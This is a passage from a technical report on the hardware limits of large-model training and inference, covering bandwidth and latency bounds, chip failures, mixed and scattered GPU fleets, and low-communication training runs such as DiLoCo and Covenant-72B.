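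The steps within an update also have to happen in order, because data must pass through every layer forwards and then backwards. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* turns this into a limit on model size for runs that split every layer across chips:

parameters ≤ training time × batch size ÷ (80 × layers × delay per exchange)

The factor of 80 is 20 training tokens per parameter times four multiplications per layer in each update. For a three-month run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters, which would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Adding chips can't raise this limit, but a larger batch can.

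With a delay of 20 ms, as between homes, the same formula would allow about 165 billion parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP even with unlimited bandwidth, roughly the compute of DeepSeek-V3's run. A batch of DeepSeek's size would raise that compute about 250-fold. Better equipment can remove only part of the delay. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Erdil points out that light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of its vacuum speed, so 1,000 km adds at least 5 ms each way. He considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers over the internet.

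### Where leading chips run out of bandwidth

Limited bandwidth starts to leave chips idle long before training runs reach the delay limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of increasing size and searched for the best combination of data, pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism at each size. They call a run efficient if its chips reach at least 80% of the arithmetic rate a single chip can sustain alone. The table gives their limits for dense models.

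| Chip and network | Arithmetic per chip, FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Network per chip, outside the machine (GB/s) | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 6 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 312 | 25 | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| H100 | 990 | 50 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all chips on its fastest links | 990 | 450 | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 990 | 450 | 5 × 10³¹ |

The A100 has a higher limit than the H100, although it is older and about a third as fast. Their simplified formula explains why. When bandwidth is the constraint, the largest efficient run grows with

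(batch size ÷ layers)² × network bandwidth⁴ × memory bandwidth² ÷ arithmetic speed⁴

A faster chip finishes its piece of the work sooner, so it needs larger pieces to stay busy while the next data arrives. Larger pieces mean that fewer chips can share the run. Between the A100 and the H100, arithmetic speed tripled while network and memory bandwidth only doubled, so the number of chips that can share a run efficiently fell. A developer can exceed that number by buying more H100s, but they will be idle more of the time.

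The formula raises its inputs to high powers, so small changes in them can change the result a lot. According to the paper, the limits could be off by a factor of 10 or 100. Three things have changed since the paper appeared in November 2024.

The limit depends on the assumed batch size. The simplified formula assumed 4 million tokens, but DeepSeek-V3, published a month later, used 63 million. If that batch was not wastefully large, the limit under the formula is about 250 times higher. Epoch AI cites a measurement by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that supports a smaller increase in batch size, to about 27 million tokens for a dataset of DeepSeek's size. With that batch size, Epoch AI's simulated limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

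Network bandwidth has also improved, this time keeping up with arithmetic speed. Rubin has four times the arithmetic speed of the H100, 4.5 times the network bandwidth outside the rack and nearly six times the memory bandwidth. By the formula, its efficient limit is about 50 times the H100's, not counting the advantage of having 72 chips on fast links instead of eight.

The third change is in the size of the runs. Epoch AI expected in 2024 that the largest would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years. At the end of 2025 it put the biggest decentralised runs at up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP and frontier models about a thousand times higher, which implies roughly 6 × 10²⁶. That is still some 30 times below even the original limit. Cost may also limit runs before bandwidth does, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP on rented H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars in 2024.

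### Slow chips and broken chips

The simulation assumed that chips never fail and always run at the same speed. Real chips sometimes fail or slow down, and in a synchronised run all the others then have to wait.

A slow chip is hard to find because it still works. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single slow chip can slow down thousands of others, and that the fault often looks like a slow network. If each chip had a one in 10,000 chance of running slow during any given update, a run on 2,048 chips would have at least one slow chip in about 19% of its updates, and a run on 100,000 chips would have one in practically all of them. Mixing leading and weaker chips also slows a run to the pace of the weaker chips, unless the developer gives them less work.

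Failures stop the entire run. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collected figures for several runs, including those of BLOOM, a multilingual open model, and Meta's OPT. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a smaller project in which one failed GPU forced the team to restart the whole job. The team kept four spare machines in addition to the 60 in use. The largest figure comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of them at Meta.

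| Run | Chips | How often trouble came |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week |
| LLM360 K2 | 480 | Hardware issues almost every week |
| OPT | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks |
| Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one every three hours |
| Meta's large cluster | about 100,000 | A failure every 18 minutes |

The projects counted different things, and the failure rate doesn't rise exactly in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta and 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only three times as often. When Meta went from 32,000 to 100,000 chips, failures rose faster than the chip count. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the smaller cluster. At that rate, a 100,000-chip cluster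 with eight GPUs per server would fail about every 50 minutes, but Meta's failed nearly three times as often.

Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000, and the whole restart took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes of training, or 44% of the time. On 32,000 chips, the same approach kept the cluster training 95 to 97% of the time.

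Meta's solution was to restart only the replica with the broken chip while the others continue training with a smaller batch. The returning replica copies the current parameters from its neighbours and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up. This cut the pause to about three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no meaningful loss of quality, though they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

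In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without stopping or reporting an error. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's training to it, and Google estimated one such event every week or two for its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to seven machines, and some of the searches took days. In training, the averaged gradient carries the error to every replica, whereas a faulty chip in inference spoils answers only for the users of its own replica.

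### Fast links and strong chips

People often combine two separate claims, that training needs fast links and that it needs strong chips. The evidence for them differs.

The case for needing fast links is stronger than the case for needing fast chips. Over home internet connections, merging a replica after each update takes 70 minutes or more, even when 168 households share the work. Inside a data centre, developers can use links slower than the best available. DeepSeek trained on chips whose link bandwidth NVIDIA had cut by more than half. Meta spreads its replicas across buildings but keeps each one within a single building, because a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Only the merging takes place between buildings.

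The formula for efficient runs does not support the second claim. By that measure the H20 is a good training chip, because its slower arithmetic gives the links more time to deliver the next data. With the H100's network connection, its bandwidth limit would be thousands of times higher than the H100's, and delay would become the constraint instead, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

A training run needs fewer chips if each one is stronger. At 39% of top speed, a three-month run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 50,000 Rubins or 1.3 million H20s. If both chips failed as often as Meta's do, the Rubin cluster would have a failure every 36 minutes and the H20 cluster one every 80 seconds. An H20 cluster that had to restart as a whole after each failure would spend nearly all its time restarting. Meta's method would keep the undamaged H20 replicas running, but Salpekar and colleagues have measured it only up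 to 98,000 chips. A million chips would also have to be spread over more buildings, with longer communication delays between them.

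## Tests of inference on weaker, mixed and scattered hardware

A training cluster of a million H20s would break down constantly, but a server with eight can generate text about as fast as a server of H100s. Comparing the two chips is the most direct test of whether memory matters more than arithmetic in decode.

### The H20 against the H100

Comparing the H20 with the H100 is nearly a controlled experiment. Both chips belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, run the same software and have equally fast links, but the H20 is far slower at arithmetic and has slightly more memory with slightly higher bandwidth. If memory bandwidth limits decode, the H20 should decode 18 to 20% faster, depending on the published bandwidth figure used for the H100, rather than several times slower.

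*Ban the H20*, a guest post by Somala in the newsletter ChinaTalk that argues for tighter export controls, reports that the H20 has a 20% higher peak token rate than the H100 and takes 25% less time per token in small batches. The H20's 20% higher memory bandwidth explains the higher peak rate but would cut the time per token by only 17%. Its larger memory may account for the rest of the reduction, since a model then fits on fewer chips, but the post does not describe the tests.

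The 20% figure goes back at least to November 2023, when SemiAnalysis published the H20's specifications. NVIDIA then had samples but had not begun mass production. The original claim of "over 20%" was therefore based on tests of early samples at best, and may have been projected from the specifications.

The H20 also leads only when the batch is small. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users by the formula for dense models, and at about 800 users for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3.

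Comparing a second pair of chips, the H100 and H200, isolates the effect of memory more cleanly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that both use the same processor. The H200 has six stacks of newer memory, compared with five stacks of older memory in the H100, and IFP attributes the H200's better inference performance to that difference.

### Prompts on one chip, answers on another

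Neither comparison gives much evidence about prefill, where the H20 should do badly. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by engineers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and Tsinghua University, has figures for this. They timed an internal trillion-parameter Moonshot model on eight-chip servers. They then calculated total throughput from these timings, so the results weren't measured in live service. The calculations assume prompts averaging 27,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens, delivered at 40 tokens per second.

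| Chips | Servers reading prompts | Servers writing answers | Requests per second | Average wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 H20s | 9 H20 | 3 H20 | 2.11 | 4.4 s |
| 32 H200s and 64 H20s, all prompts to the H200s | 4 H200 | 8 H20 | 2.45 | 1.7 s |
| The same chips, only long prompts to the H200s | 4 H200 and 3 H20 | 5 H20 | 3.24 | 2.2 s |

When all the servers use H20s, three-quarters of them only process prompts, a step called prefill. Each H20 server processes 0.23 prompts per second and each H200 server 0.61, so one H200 does the prefill work of about 2.6 H20s, although its top arithmetic speed is 6.7 times as high. The gap in prefill is narrower because chips seldom reach their top arithmetic speed, even in prefill, and short prompts in particular leave them waiting for memory or for other chips.

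In this example, three servers generating answers (decode) keep up with nine processing prompts. Each server has eight H20s, and one can generate answers for about 20 users at once. The ratio would differ for customers who send short questions and want long answers.

The simplest division of labour, in which the H200s read every prompt and the H20s write every answer, raises throughput by only 16%. The H20s could write answers for 6.25 requests per second, but the H200s can read prompts for only 2.45, so most of the H20s' capacity goes unused. Moonshot's engineers raise throughput by 54% by sending only prompts longer than 19,400 tokens, about half of all prompts, to the H200s and letting some H20 servers read the rest.

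The gain falls to about 15% at equal cost, by the engineers' figures. This implies that an H200 costs about twice as much as an H20. A buyer who could get no H200s would need about 147 H20s to match the best mixed fleet, with 83 of them replacing its 32 H200s.

The two kinds of chip can be in different buildings. The simulated fleet uses 13 of the 100 Gbps available between two data centres. This works because the model is a hybrid, in which only a quarter of the layers keep a KV cache that grows with the conversation and the others keep a fixed-size summary. Splitting an ordinary model between data centres is much harder. When the engineers ran MiniMax-M2.5, an open model with a full cache in every layer, one server of eight H200s produced 60 Gbps of cache while reading 32,000-token prompts. They estimate that 512 H200s would need 3.8 Tbps for this model, compared with 170 Gbps for one of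 the hybrids.

The weaker chip in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, the H20, was unusually suitable because it has more memory than the H100, while most weaker chips have less. *Cronus* (2025) describes two problems with chips that have less memory. If the weaker chip reads the prompts, users wait a long time for the first token. If it writes the answers, it runs out of memory for users' caches, and the stronger chip sits idle until it catches up. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (2025) recommends matching each phase to the chip that suits it, even if the chips come from different vendors.

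Dividing the work by phase is still rough. *Tessera* (2026) breaks the work into kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs one after another, and times each one on an A100 and on an L40S, a newer NVIDIA card with much slower memory. The L40S was faster on 45% of the prefill kernels and 57% of the decode kernels. If decode depended only on memory bandwidth, the A100 should have been faster on nearly all the decode kernels. These percentages don't weight kernels by running time, so they don't contradict the H20 result, but they suggest that a provider could get more from a mixed fleet by dividing the work more finely.

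### Cards connected by the internet

The oldest well-known system for running large models on scattered hardware is Petals. *Petals* (2022) proposed that volunteers each hold a few layers of a model and pass results along over the internet. The system ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. Borzunov and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models over the Internet*, added methods for coping with machines that disconnect without warning. They tested the system on Llama 2 70B in simulations and in a real setup across two continents. It was up to ten times faster than the usual alternative of keeping most of the model in one computer's main memory and copying it to the graphics card piece by piece.

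*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that assigns a model's layers to unequal machines. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends Petals to spend less time waiting for the network. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), from Prime Intellect, a start-up that specialises in decentralised AI, reports a much larger run in which contributors around the world lent their chips to generate training data.

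| Test | Model | Hardware | Links | Tokens per second, each user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | Llama 2 70B | Volunteers' GPUs | Internet | Up to 6 | Hundreds of tokens per second |
| Tong and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Five RTX 5090s, two RTX 4090s | Public network, 10 ms delay | Not given | 0.40 requests per second |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-30B | One A100, two consumer cards | 280–643 Mbps, across North America | 3.4 | 108 tokens per second |
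| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-30B | Three RTX 5090s | 20 Mbps, simulated | 2.1 | 67 tokens per second |
| Prime Intellect | DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models | 1,253 GPUs | Internet | Not given | 4 million answers in three days |

Speeds per user stay in the range calculated for the ten households, even though most of these models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, because moving data between distant machines takes so much of the time. Chen and colleagues ran the older Petals software on three cards and found that moving data between machines took 18% of the time when the cards were in one data centre, and 57% when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

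As with the households, total output falls much less than speed does. Chen and colleagues keep the cards busy with other users' requests while results are travelling, and they compress the results. Their best setup produced 117 tokens per second on 45 Gbps links and 67 on 20 Mbps links, which have about 2,000 times less bandwidth. They intend the system for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large collections of documents.

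Speculative decoding can reduce output over slow links because it adds network traffic. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, a small model proposes many alternative continuations, which have to be sent over the network. Even after they discarded the least promising 60%, speculation lowered output from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250 Mbps. DeepSeek-V3's one-token guesses would add much less traffic.

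Chen and colleagues price each card at $0.56 per hour, so the three cards spread across North America cost about $4.30 per million tokens. Erdil estimated $1.10 for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, with slightly more active parameters and more than 30 times the speed per user. His figure is a calculation for a well-filled data centre, so the true gap is probably smaller. At 20 Mbps, using fewer cards cut the cost from about $12 to under $7 per million tokens. Moving the KV cache to main memory let two cards hold the whole model, which removed one trip over the network.

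Consumer cards also have less memory, so more of them are needed. According to *DeServe* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model needs two H100s or eight RTX 4090s, which is four times as many cards before any loss from the network. A message between the two coasts of the United States takes about 60 ms, three times the delay assumed for the ten households.

Tong and colleagues compared their scheduler with HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware, and found that theirs processed up to 3.6 times as many requests. They rented the machines in several data centres, although they describe them as volunteers' nodes. The 10 ms delay between the machines is shorter than the delay between most homes. They did not run the same model on leading chips, so their test gives no substitution ratio.

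SYNTHETIC-2 is the largest of these runs. It is also the closest to frontier models, because it ran DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and structure as DeepSeek-V3. Prime Intellect's launch post describes splitting the model by layers across machines ranging from H100 servers to gaming cards. Contributors supplied 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s each, which together held 736 of the 1,253 GPUs. The rest included many RTX 3090s and 4090s.

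The published configuration for DeepSeek-R1 is more modest than the launch post suggests. It requires either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. Consumer cards could do useful work on the smaller models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, so the run is weak evidence that gaming cards can serve a frontier-size model. It does show that chips in different places can produce many answers when speed doesn't matter.

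When a provider uses strangers' machines instead of its own chips, a contributor might run a cheaper model and claim payment for the expensive one. To catch this, Prime Intellect had contributors send compact fingerprints of their intermediate results. Checking an answer this way took about 25 times less computation than generating it again, and the checks wrongly rejected 37 of the 4 million answers.

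Home computers can also form small clusters. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) splits a model across Intel PCs that have no separate graphics cards.

### Racks of leading chips

Scattered cards do best when users can wait. For data-centre chips, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report results from InferenceX, an open benchmark that runs current models at many different speeds. For each setup, it records how fast one user gets tokens and how many tokens each chip produces in total. In one example, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut output per chip about 30-fold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

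A simple model explains what this does to the substitution ratio. Suppose that the time for each token is a fixed delay plus a small amount for each user in the batch. The fixed delay sets a top speed, which a group of chips reaches only with hardly any users. Output per chip then falls in a straight line as the required speed rises:

output per chip = largest output × (1 − required speed ÷ top speed)

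In an invented example, a leading chip has three times the maximum output of a weaker one, and their top speeds are 200 and 100 tokens per second. If output falls linearly as speed rises, the substitution ratio is 3.2 weaker chips per leading chip when users need 10 tokens per second, 4.5 when they need 50, and 9 when they need 80. Above 100, no number of weaker chips is enough. Real output doesn't fall linearly, but the ratio will also rise with speed for any weaker setup with a lower top speed.

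InferenceX has measured some of these gaps, mostly as performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis tested a software fix for the B200, an eight-chip-server version of Blackwell, combined with a 4-bit number format. On a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, the combination brought a gain of 4.0 times at 22 tokens per second per user and 8.2 times at 110. In another comparison, the B200's cost advantage over the H200 hardly changed with speed. The B200 was 2.7 to 2.95 times cheaper per token from 30 to 90 tokens per second.

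Most of that second gap came from the number format. Blackwell chips can compute directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, but Hopper chips can't. When the B200 had to use the older 4-bit integer format, it lost nearly all of its advantage over the H200. An old chip can therefore become less competitive when developers adopt formats its processor doesn't support, even though its memory and links haven't changed.

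Racks have a further advantage on mixture-of-experts models because more chips share the fastest links. On DeepSeek-R1, SemiAnalysis could spread the experts over 32 chips in an NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but over at most eight with B200 servers. On Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, spreading the experts over more chips in a rack raised peak output from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per chip.

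Memory also matters in these racks. The GB300 version of the NVL72 has 288 GB per chip, compared with 192 GB in the older GB200 version. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the GB300 delivered 2.3 times the performance per dollar at middling speeds, even though each chip costs about 20% more to run. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the extra memory, which makes room for a wider spread of experts. It also reports that the older Hopper chips struggle to run Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, at all.

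The rack's advantage disappears when a server has only one user. On GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, the fastest NVL72 result was 181 tokens per second. A single server of eight B200s reached 340 with TileRT, software that keeps one large program running on the chips instead of starting thousands of small ones for every token. TileRT is an expensive way to serve users because each server handles one request at a time, but Xiaomi and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, already use it for their premium fast services.

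The result also shows that memory bandwidth isn't the only limit on inference speed. Eight B200s can read 64 TB per second, and GLM-5 has to read about 42 GB per token at 8-bit precision, so their memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. Even TileRT gets less than a quarter of that. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the delay in starting and synchronising programs, which faster memory doesn't shorten.

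Software can affect these comparisons as much as hardware does. When DeepSeek released its V4 models, AMD's data-centre chips at first produced 20 tokens per second each. After 31 improvements to the code, they produced 2,256. NVIDIA's inference software also handled the new models badly at first, according to SemiAnalysis. A substitution ratio measured in the first weeks after a model's release may mostly reflect which vendor had finished optimising its software for that model.

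### Long sessions and unreliable machines

Most of the tests on scattered hardware used short exchanges. Chen and colleagues generated 128 tokens per request. Coding agents put a much heavier load on memory because they resend the whole session to the model at every step. SemiAnalysis built a second benchmark, AgentX, that replays recorded sessions of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens. A provider that keeps the KV cache between steps can avoid recomputing up to 99% of that input, but it needs memory or storage to hold the cache.

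The ten households with 20 gaming cards would struggle with sessions this long. Sixteen cards hold DeepSeek-V3 with room for about 200,000 tokens of cache, and a single session of median length would fill 70% of that. If the provider drops the session's cache to make room for another user, the chain has to process the session again. This sends 2 GB across every boundary and takes nearly three minutes on a 100 Mbps line.

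Reliability is harder to judge from these experiments. Tong and colleagues designed their system to reassign layers when a machine leaves, but they measured only how quickly the scheduler produces a new plan (under 10 ms for 256 GPUs), not how users are affected when machines drop out. Prime Intellect's software breaks up a group when one of its machines fails and gives the work to another group, but the company has published no figures on how often this happened.

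## Experiments in training over slow links

Training is harder than inference to spread over slow links because its replicas have to keep merging their updates. Researchers have made replicas merge less often and send less each time. They have trained models of up to 72 billion parameters this way, mostly on leading chips.

### Letting replicas train alone

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave low-communication training its best-known form. They worked at Google DeepMind and built on federated averaging, an older way of training one model on many poorly connected devices. Their procedure repeats five steps:

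1. All replicas start with the same parameters.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of updates, called local steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from its starting ones.
4. The replicas average these differences.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to change the starting parameters, and every replica continues from the result.

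For M replicas, steps 3 to 5 amount to

average change = (1 ÷ M) × the sum over all replicas of (starting parameters − new parameters)

next starting parameters = second optimizer (starting parameters, average change)

If the second optimizer only subtracted the average change, the result would be the plain average of the replicas. Douillard and colleagues treat the average change as a gradient and add momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the current one. This gave much better models than plain averaging.

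Traffic falls in proportion to the number of local steps. Douillard and colleagues report that DiLoCo, with eight replicas and 500 times less communication, did as well as fully synchronised training on C4, a standard collection of web text. Epoch AI describes the loss in quality as small but not zero. These early tests used small models, with no more than about a billion parameters.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain why infrequent merging works. A gradient changes sharply from one update to the next and is useful only for the parameters that produced it, so replicas have to exchange gradients immediately. Parameters change slowly, so replicas that have trained separately for a while are still close enough to average, even if the copies they exchange are a few updates old.

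If households trained DeepSeek-V3 on two gaming cards each, with 168 households per replica, merging the replicas after every update would take 32 years over the whole run. Merging after every 500 local steps would cut that to about 23 days. But DiLoCo only reduces traffic between replicas, so the households within a replica would still have to send each other intermediate results for every token.

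### Sending only the largest changes

Replicas can also send less data. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) compressed the changes that replicas send and merged the replicas less often. Their software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for each change's value and 12 bits for its position. Each block therefore takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The replicas merge only once every 30 updates.

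Throwing away 98% of the changes would ruin the model if they were lost for good. Each replica therefore keeps what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes, a method called error feedback:

sent = compress (0.95 × leftover + new change)

next leftover = 0.95 × leftover + new change − sent

Suppose a parameter changes by 0.3 in every round and only totals above 1 are large enough to send. The running total is 0.3 after the first round, then 0.59, 0.86 and 1.11, so the replica sends it in the fourth round. Small changes that continue in the same direction are therefore sent late, while those that cancel out are never sent and use no bandwidth.

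The compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 GB. Each participant downloads the updates of all the others and adds them up itself, so the download grows with the number of participants. It is about 37 GB with 20 participants, and with 146 it would be as large as one uncompressed update, unless an intermediary added the updates together first.

### Training while the data travels

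In plain DiLoCo, the replicas wait during each merge. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues removed most of this wait in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025). They divide the parameters into fragments and merge them at different times. With 24 fragments, each merged once every 24 updates, the replicas exchange one fragment per update instead of the whole model every 24 updates. The total traffic is unchanged, but the peak is 24 times lower. Replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply its average a few updates late. Epoch AI estimates the combined saving in bandwidth, including 4-bit quantisation, at about 100 times.

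The replicas in Streaming DiLoCo still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken or slow replica holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that constraint. Each replica trains at its own speed and reports its progress to a central program, the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of replicas (usually one), plus a short grace period for others that are nearly ready. It then averages what it has, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more data since the last merge, and sends the result back.

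This matters for weaker hardware because a cluster of weak chips has more parts that can fail. The Google team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, about three times the rate in Meta's cluster of 100,000 chips. The table gives the share of chip time that went into useful training. The comparison system is ordinary synchronised training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure.

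| Simulated chips | Synchronised | 8 independent replicas | 16 independent replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

At 1.2 million chips, a failure comes every 26 seconds, three times as often as in the hypothetical cluster of 1.3 million H20s. Independent replicas could therefore make the H20 cluster workable, but the evidence comes from simulated failures. The team trained models of at most 9 billion parameters on roughly a thousand real chips, and reduced the amount of training data per update whenever a simulated chip failed. In the main test, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with failures simulated for 1.2 million chips averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 69.7 for synchronised training.

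The same team also ran four replicas on one type of Google's TPU accelerators and four on another, and adjusted the number of chips per replica. The slowest replicas still ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added a further 10% of artificial variation. When the syncer waited for all eight replicas, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. With the grace period, they did useful work all the time, and the model was about as good. Without the grace period, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7, because the syncer usually merged one replica at a time.

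A developer could use this method to add older data-centre chips to a run on newer ones. Both types of TPU in the test came from Google's data centres, and each replica ran on a tightly linked group of TPUs, so the test doesn't cover gaming cards.

### What each extra replica costs

Replicas that train separately end up with different weights, and averaging them recovers only part of what synchronised training would have learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, trained with one, two, four and eight replicas. Each run divided the same total amount of data among its replicas, which merged every 30 updates.

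With eight replicas, the smallest model's prediction error was 3.9% higher than with synchronised training. The gap narrowed steadily as models grew, to 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. With two replicas, the largest of these models did slightly better than with synchronised training, and Charles and colleagues confirmed the advantage on models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. A single replica that uses the second optimizer also beats ordinary training, so the better optimizer hides part of the penalty for splitting training across replicas.

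An increase of 1% in prediction error sounds trivial, but reducing the error gets expensive as models improve. Epoch AI converts the results into computing power and estimates that going from one replica to eight costs as much as training with 1.5 times less compute. If each doubling of the number of replicas adds the same percentage, the penalty is

extra compute ≈ replicas^0.195

or about 14% per doubling. At 10,000 replicas, the formula gives a factor of six, which is Epoch AI's figure. It calls this a naive extrapolation. Ten thousand is 1,250 times the largest number that Charles and colleagues tested, and 500 times the limit of 20 in the Covenant-72B run.

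The true penalty could be lower at frontier size, because the gap shrank as models grew. It could also be higher, because with more replicas, each gets less data. DeepSeek-V3's batches held 15,360 passages, so 10,000 replicas would each receive one or two passages per local step, and their updates would be very noisy. Larger batches would help. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than synchronised training does, but only up to eight replicas.

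The penalty depends on the number of replicas, not the number of chips. If 10,000 households formed replicas of 168 households each, there would be only about 60 replicas, and the same formula would give a factor of 2.2. However, the households in each replica would have to split a model among themselves and handle the resulting traffic.

### The large runs and their hardware

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was an early large run with this approach. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first globally trained model with 10 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the servers trained separately for 100 updates, which took about 38 minutes, then spent 7 minutes merging their results in 8-bit numbers. Lidin and colleagues report that merging took 8.3 minutes when the most servers took part. With either figure, the chips were training for a little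 over 80% of the time.

Covenant-72B was seven times larger and wasted less time. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, and merging took about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Anyone could join without approval and be paid through a blockchain. A program called a validator checked whether each submitted update reduced the model's error on a small sample of data. To catch participants who copied others' work, it also checked that the update helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 of those updates went into the model, so about 30% went unused.

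The reported speed of Covenant-72B's links is doubtful. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At 500 megabits per second, downloading 37 GB of updates would take ten minutes rather than the reported 70 seconds. At 500 megabytes per second, it would take 75 seconds. Either the participants had links about eight times faster than stated, or they exchanged less data than the method implies. At the stated speeds, they would have spent about 60% of the time training, which is still usable.

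The table compares the main runs. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues did not train the largest model, but Epoch AI gives the compute for theirs. For the other models trained whole on each node, compute totals use the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. Consilience is from Nous Research, another decentralised-training start-up, and its figures cover only the first part of a longer project. Pluralis Research measured the compute for its own model, Pluralis-8B.

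| Run | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (FLOP) | Participants at one time | Hardware of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 | 8 H100s |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 | 1.2 | 3 × 10²³ | Not given | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 | 5 × 10²³ | 17 on average, at most 20 | At least 8 B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3 × 10²² | About 60, plus 44 of Pluralis's own | One GPU, mostly consumer or workstation cards |

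In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. The Pluralis run, which ended in June 2026, used about a fifteenth as much compute as Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B is also a reasonably good model for its cost. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2. The models had different training data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the slow links. Size alone isn't enough, though. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their benchmarks, despite having four times as many parameters.

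In INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, which are often described as training over the internet, participants merged their model updates over the internet but did the rest of the training inside servers with eight H100s or B200s connected by NVIDIA's fastest links. The runs show that separate groups of leading chips can train a large model together over slow connections, but not that weak chips can train one.

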